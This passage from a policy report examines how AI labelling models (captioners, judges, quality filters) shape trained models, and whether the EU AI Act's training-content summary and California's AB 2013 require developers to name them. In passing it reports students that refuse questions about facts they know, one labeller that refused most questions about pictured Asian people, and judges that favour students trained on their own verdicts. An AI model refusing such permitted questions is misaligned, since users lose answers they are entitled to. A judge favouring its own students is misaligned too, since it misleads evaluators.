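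Developers can also retrain the labelling model. For Hunyuan-Recap100M, a collection of 100 million captioned images, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent trained Qwen2-VL-7B to imitate about 43,000 captions that GPT-4o had written and people had reviewed. The resulting captioner wrote eight captions for each of many other images, and two larger models checked the details in each caption. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the captioner to prefer the best caption over the worst, matching each pair for length so that it wouldn't just learn to write shorter captions. They later repeated this step with new captions from the improved captioner.

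The share of captions with no invented details rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen model to 77.9% for the improved one. The researchers also ran a version of the labeller swap, training one student on 20 million captions from the original model and another on 20 million from the improved one. When the students described new pictures, 65.1% of the first student's captions and 73.9% of the second's had no invented details. After light fine-tuning, the figures were 66.2% and 71.9%. The gap between the students was much smaller than the 30-point gap between the captioners, although the captioners' figures come from different pictures.

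These results are less certain because GPT-4o both wrote the captions that the captioner first imitated and decided which details counted as invented.

A student that invents less may still recognize less in some subjects. The second student recognized more things on average across 20 subjects (43.8% against 40.0%), but fewer celebrities (27.1% against 34.5%). A more cautious captioner may name fewer people, although with only about 60 pictures per subject, the drop could be due to chance.

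### Replacing machine labels with human ones

The Allen Institute for AI avoided machine captions when it built PixMo, the training data for its Molmo models, which answer questions about images. It asked people to describe 712,000 images aloud for at least 60 to 90 seconds each (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, *Molmo and PixMo*, 2024). People give more detail when they speak than when they type, and the recordings show that they didn't paste in a chatbot's description.

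The researchers also trained a student on GPT-4o's captions of the same images, in effect replacing the human labellers with a model.

| Captions used in training | Quality of the student's captions | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts of speech | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| Transcripts tidied by a language model | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| Both kinds of transcript | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o's captions | 52.9 | 77.5 |

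Human captions made little difference to these scores, and people slightly preferred the student trained on GPT-4o's captions. That student won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The case for human captions therefore depends on the habits and blind spots they might keep out of the student, which these scores don't measure. Human captions are also expensive, because the 1.3 million recordings, at a minute or more each, total over 21,000 hours of speech.

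Even these labels passed through a text-only language model, which removed hesitations from the transcripts and made their style more uniform. The model couldn't see the pictures, so it had no visual blind spots to pass on, but its preferences in wording could still reach the student.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor project, relies on models more heavily. It again collected spoken descriptions, this time of 104,000 videos. A language model rewrote the transcripts and merged them with captions that Molmo had written for individual frames. Annotators also wrote a separate set of 140,000 questions about videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted each answer from a machine-written caption, and the annotators accepted it or asked for changes. Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that a model's suggested labels can make annotators less accurate when the model is wrong.

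## Whether training disclosures should name labelling models

Researchers have to know which labelling model a developer used before they can test its influence by swapping it for another. Customers, auditors and outside researchers usually rely on a provenance disclosure for this information. This is a developer's statement of where its training data came from and how it processed that data. The European Union has required such statements since August 2025. Developers must name a commercial model that ranked chatbot answers, but they don't have to name one that wrote image captions or scored web pages.

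### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data, by which the Commission means another AI model's outputs used directly to train a model, as in distillation and AI feedback. If a general-purpose model on the market produced the data, the developer must name that model and link to its summary where one exists. The developer need only describe any other model, including its own unreleased ones.

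The section does not apply to the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", and the Commission gives writing text descriptions of images as one example of enrichment.

| What the model does | How the form treats it | Must the developer name the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 300,000 pairs of answers | AI feedback, under Section 2.5 | Yes |
| Captions a billion photographs | Enrichment, which Section 2.5 excludes | No |
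| Scores web pages so that the developer can keep the best | Data selection, which Section 3.2 excludes | No |
| Flags illegal content for removal | A general description, under Section 3.2 | No |

If the captions average 100 words, the model wrote 100 billion words of training text, yet the summary would name it only because of its 300,000 verdicts.

The rules are stricter for human labelling than for model labelling. Section 2.6 requires developers to describe datasets that people labelled on commission. A developer who paid people to describe pictures, as the Allen Institute did for PixMo, would report that work there, but could leave out the captioning if GPT-4o had done it instead.

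The boundary is also hard to apply. Section 2.5 covers training directly on another model's outputs but excludes text descriptions of images. A student model that learns to write captions by imitating a captioner fits both categories, so two careful developers could report the same training differently.

The rules for public datasets leave another gap. Developers report synthetic data from publicly available collections under Section 2.1, which requires names and links only for large datasets. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data in its modality, such as text or images. A collection of preference labels is tiny compared with a web crawl, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming the collection or the model that labelled it.

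Section 2.1 covers quality filters in slightly more detail. A developer who used only part of a large public dataset must indicate the "general approach to selecting those parts". The developer could probably meet this requirement by stating that a classifier selected educational pages, without naming the model whose scores the classifier was trained on.

The Commission's aims may explain why it left captioners out. Its notice is mostly about copyright and other legal rights, and the Commission wants descriptions of unreleased generators partly to stop developers from evading the rest of the form. A developer could otherwise train one model on undisclosed books and a second model on the first one's text. This is less of a risk with a captioner, because it describes pictures whose sources the developer has to report anyway.

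Other aims in the same notice also apply to captioners. The Commission wants companies that build on a model to be able to assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination, and it wants researchers to be able to study the model's limitations. A captioner that guesses the gender of workers whose faces can't be seen is relevant to both aims.

### Deadlines and enforcement

The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and can leave gaps in their disclosures if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

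The form does not seem to have changed. The notice allowed for a review before enforcement began, but at the end of May 2026 the European Commission still had the July 2025 version on its website. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026).

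Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the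 market.

In late November, enforcement still seemed to be limited to information requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow these requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The requests reported so far have concerned security, safety and copyright. Labelling models are unlikely to become a priority, since developers can leave most of them out of their disclosures and still comply.

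### What the published summaries contain

Few developers published summaries at first. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without meaningful summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites and model repositories, and by January 2026 had found five documents to assess. Four were official summaries, and the fifth was a data file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the EU form.

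The researchers drew up 242 questions about the quality of a summary and gave more weight to important information. Their transparency score measures whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and their usefulness score measures whether readers can find and understand them. The last column shows the transparency score for Sections 2.5 and 2.6 of the form, which cover synthetic data and other sources.

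| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% | 8.9% |

Hugging Face lost points because its summary left out the field for generators on the market and put their details in the field for other models. Blankvoort and colleagues considered this easy to fix and judged the SmolLM3, Apertus and Bria summaries to be good efforts overall.

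These scores measure how well developers filled in the form, so they don't show whether the form covers enough. A developer who answers "no" to the question about synthetic data can skip the questions that follow without losing points. If a model had written every caption in an image generator's training data, the developer could rely on the exclusion, answer "no" and still get full marks for that part.

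The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has continued the search. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). In early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of the 80. Its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives a usefulness score for synthetic and other data in 56 cases, and 22 of those scores are zero. A developer can answer the questions and still score zero. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2.6 scored 100 for transparency and zero for usefulness on the same part.

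OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had one of the better results for this part, scoring 89 for transparency and 70 for usefulness. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated synthetic data. It also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" that produced examples for tasks such as coding, safety and understanding images, but doesn't name them.

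The summary does not identify any model as a judge, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 ranked answers, wrote them or did both. This is partly because Section 2.5 of the form covers distillation and AI feedback together and has no field for a model's role. OpenAI also doesn't name a captioning model, although it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a billion images and represented some audio and video through transcripts, captions or metadata. It describes its quality filters only by saying that it filtered the data for quality and safety.

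Even when a disclosure names a model, the name can be unclear. GPT-5.6 comes in at least three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab has found a summary only for Luna. The lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) likewise notes that the generator named in an earlier OpenAI summary may not be uniquely identifiable and that the list may be incomplete.

The summary for an image generator from Getty Images suggests that the exclusion can leave a lot of labelling undisclosed. It lists 479 million licensed images and up to 120 billion tokens of text for "image data enrichment". That is up to about 250 tokens per image, much more than a typical photo caption has, so a model may have written much of the text, but the entry doesn't name one.

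### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with labels more directly but doesn't require developers to identify who or what produced them. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish documentation about their training data. They must describe the types of labels in any labelled dataset and disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.

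A developer could presumably satisfy the rule on label types by writing "image captions" or "preference rankings", whether the labels came from a thousand people or a single model. A developer who replaced web text with machine-written captions would also have to disclose that modification, but could do so without naming the model that wrote them.

The law also requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data generation. Describing its purpose is optional, and developers do not have to name any models. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that has some of the same statistical characteristics. A generated photograph based on real photographs fits that definition. A caption for a real photograph fits less well, and a judgment comparing two answers hardly fits at all.

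Someone who read a developer's European and Californian disclosures together might learn that the developer trained on image captions and that a certain model produced synthetic data, but they couldn't tell whether that model wrote the captions.

### What voluntary formats can record

Several voluntary formats can include information about labelling models. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, includes questions about how the creators obtained and checked each piece of data. One example it gives of such data is a model's guess about a person's age. Another question is whether the labelling software is available.

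Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to recording what someone would need to swap one labelling model for another. Its extension for responsible AI has a field for machine annotation tools, including details that would let others repeat the annotation. Another field is for the annotation protocol, and a developer could put the captioner's prompt there.

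The Data Provenance Standards, from a group of large companies called the Data & Trust Alliance, have a field for the method that produced the data. That field could tell a buyer that a machine was involved, but a general category would not identify the model.

AI bills of materials, which list a system's components, are weaker at disclosing labelling models. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can link a model to its training datasets and describe how developers prepared the data. A developer could mention a captioning model in the free text, but an auditor searching thousands of such files would have trouble finding it.

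These formats work best for public datasets, because the information can travel with the data to every developer who uses it. They do little about private data, since a company that keeps its training set secret doesn't have to publish a Croissant file for it.

### What names would make possible

If training disclosures named labelling models, auditors who found a fault in one could identify the models that might have inherited it. LLaVA, for example, tended to call delivery drivers male when their gender was not visible. Auditors could start with the image generators trained on LLaVA's captions, instead of testing every generator or guessing which to test.

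Disclosure would also let buyers find out whether two products were trained with the same judge. A company might use one chatbot to write reports and another to catch its mistakes, but if the same judge was used to train both, they may share its blind spots. Products from different companies may not be independent, and even judges from different model families made many of the same errors in Kohli's tests.

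Naming the labelling model would be especially useful to people who evaluate models. Judges can favour students trained on their verdicts, so an evaluator who knew that GPT-4o had ranked a student's training data could avoid this bias with very little effort by choosing a different judge.

Naming the labelling model would also show researchers when a judge shares a base model with the student, which is when hidden preferences passed through scores most clearly. The shifts in those experiments were very small, so this is a weaker reason for disclosure, but knowing the judge would still help researchers decide where to look for larger shifts.

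Naming the models would also let outsiders repeat a developer's labelling. Much of the best evidence on transfer comes from developers who published their methods. Researchers could study the delta-learning pairs in Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute had released the data and named the models that wrote the answers.

There is little direct evidence that disclosure would reduce inherited faults. Customers might ignore the names, and developers might all keep using the same popular captioner. The stronger argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't measure a labeller's influence on a commercial model without knowing which labeller the developer used.

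### Objections to naming

Developers treat their data pipelines as trade secrets, and choosing a good captioner can be commercially valuable. The Commission accepts this in principle. Its notice requires detail only where people need it to exercise their rights, and is meant to protect confidential information about how developers curate data.

The secrecy argument is weak for names alone, because the form already requires the names of models used for distillation or AI feedback, and a competitor would probably learn at least as much from a judge's name as from a captioner's. The argument is stronger for prompts. In the experiments on species captions, the instructions made more difference than the choice of captioner, so publishing the prompt would give competitors more valuable information than naming the model.

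OpenAI and some other companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A developer that named its captioner might also reveal a breach of these licence terms and face a lawsuit. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* similarly warns that disclosing data sources in the public EU summaries may put developers at legal risk.

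Some developers might give vaguer answers or switch to a worse labeller with a more permissive licence. But a company whose terms were broken has a legitimate interest in finding out. Developers already have to name judges, which carries the same risk, so extending the rule to captioners would add potential disputes but not a new kind of dispute.

Long chains of models could make full disclosure unmanageable. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced 350 links for four language models, an average of nearly 90 each. A list that long would be tedious to compile and hard to read.

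Each developer could instead name only the models it used itself and link to their summaries, as Section 2.5 already requires for synthetic data. Readers could then follow the chain one step at a time, though at present they would soon reach a model without a summary. GPT-4o, which ranked the answers for Tulu 3, came out in 2024, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish its summary. Many newer models also lack one.

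The best objection to naming labelling models is that a name reveals little about what the labeller did. In Yue and Vance's experiment, an OLMo judge produced a student that refused questions about 7% of the former-state capitals it knew. With a stricter threshold, the same judge produced a student that refused 89%. A public summary that named only "OLMo" would be identical in both cases.

The labelling model's version also matters. The study of brand preferences in Tulu 3 had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that had labelled the data, which made its result harder to interpret. A list of names could even mislead readers who assume that a captioner with a good reputation produced good captions whatever its instructions.

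Knowing the labelling model's name lets an evaluator avoid using the same model as a judge, and it tells a researcher which model to test. But the name alone isn't enough to predict the student model's behaviour, which is a reason to disclose more.

### Public names, regulators or a fuller record

The simplest reform would require developers to publish each labelling model's name, exact version and role. "GPT-5.5 ranked answers and captioned images" would be far more informative than a list of models that generated synthetic data. The evidence most strongly supports naming judges, because evaluators need the name to avoid inflated scores. Naming captioners would be useful but incomplete, since caption length and the captioning instructions also change the student.

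Naming the labelling model would help least for quality filters, because auditors need the classifier itself or a sample of the pages it rejected. Knowing that a Llama model had scored the training examples for FineWeb-Edu's classifier would not have revealed the classifier's preference for Wikipedia's style.

Disclosing labelling models only to regulators would protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of lawsuits. Much of the legal basis for this already exists in the AI Act, which requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they cleaned and filtered their data. They must also give some of this information to companies that build on their models. The AI Office could ask about labelling models without changing the public form.

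Regulators would then have to do the analysis themselves. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they also have recent security incidents to deal with. Nearly all the research on transfer has come from universities, companies and independent groups, and under this design they would not see the disclosures. Independent evaluators would also keep using judges without knowing whether those judges had helped train the models being tested.

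A fuller record, with one entry for each labelling job, would fit the evidence best because it would cover the settings that mattered in experiments.

| What the record would contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and role | Judges of similar size produced students with very different refusal rates |
| Prompt or scoring instructions | Better instructions improved species recognition more than a change of captioner did |
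| Threshold or selection rule | The same judge produced very different refusal rates at two thresholds |
| Share of the data labelled | Making a fifth of the captions short improved an image generator's results on short prompts |
| Items the labeller declined | One model refused most questions about pictured Asian people, while several others refused almost none |
| Human checks | Labels that mostly agreed with people's still produced a false pattern |

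The entry for human checks should state how many errors go in each direction. In the earlier example of 400 checked captions, the captioner wrongly wrote "man" 48 times and "woman" 8 times, an imbalance that the 86% agreement rate alone would not show.

Keeping such a record shouldn't take much extra work, since a developer already needs most of the information to run the labelling job. The pipeline behind Nucleus-Image, for example, stores the source of every caption. Reconstructing the details for old datasets would be harder, but a rule could let developers leave gaps if they explain them, as the EU does for models released before August 2025.

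Publishing the whole record would give away prompts and other methods, but developers could publish only part of it. The public part could list each model's name, version, role and share of the data, with shares given in broad ranges like those the EU form uses for dataset size. Evaluators could use this to choose an independent judge. Regulators, and auditors bound by confidentiality, could also see the prompts, thresholds and results of human checks, which would give auditors enough to rerun the labelling on a sample.

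For labelling, a broad range would often be enough, since it matters whether a model captioned 5% or 95% of a collection, but probably not whether it captioned 94% or 95%. Ranges would still disappoint some advocates of transparency. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for replacing its proposal for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets with approximate ranges.

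The Commission could bring captioners into the public summary by deleting the exclusion from Section 2.5 and adding a field for each model's role. Quality filters would need a separate question, because the student never trains on their scores. Developers can already disclose both kinds of model in the optional field for additional comments in each part of the form. OpenAI entered "N/A" in that field in the synthetic data part of its form for GPT-6 Astra.
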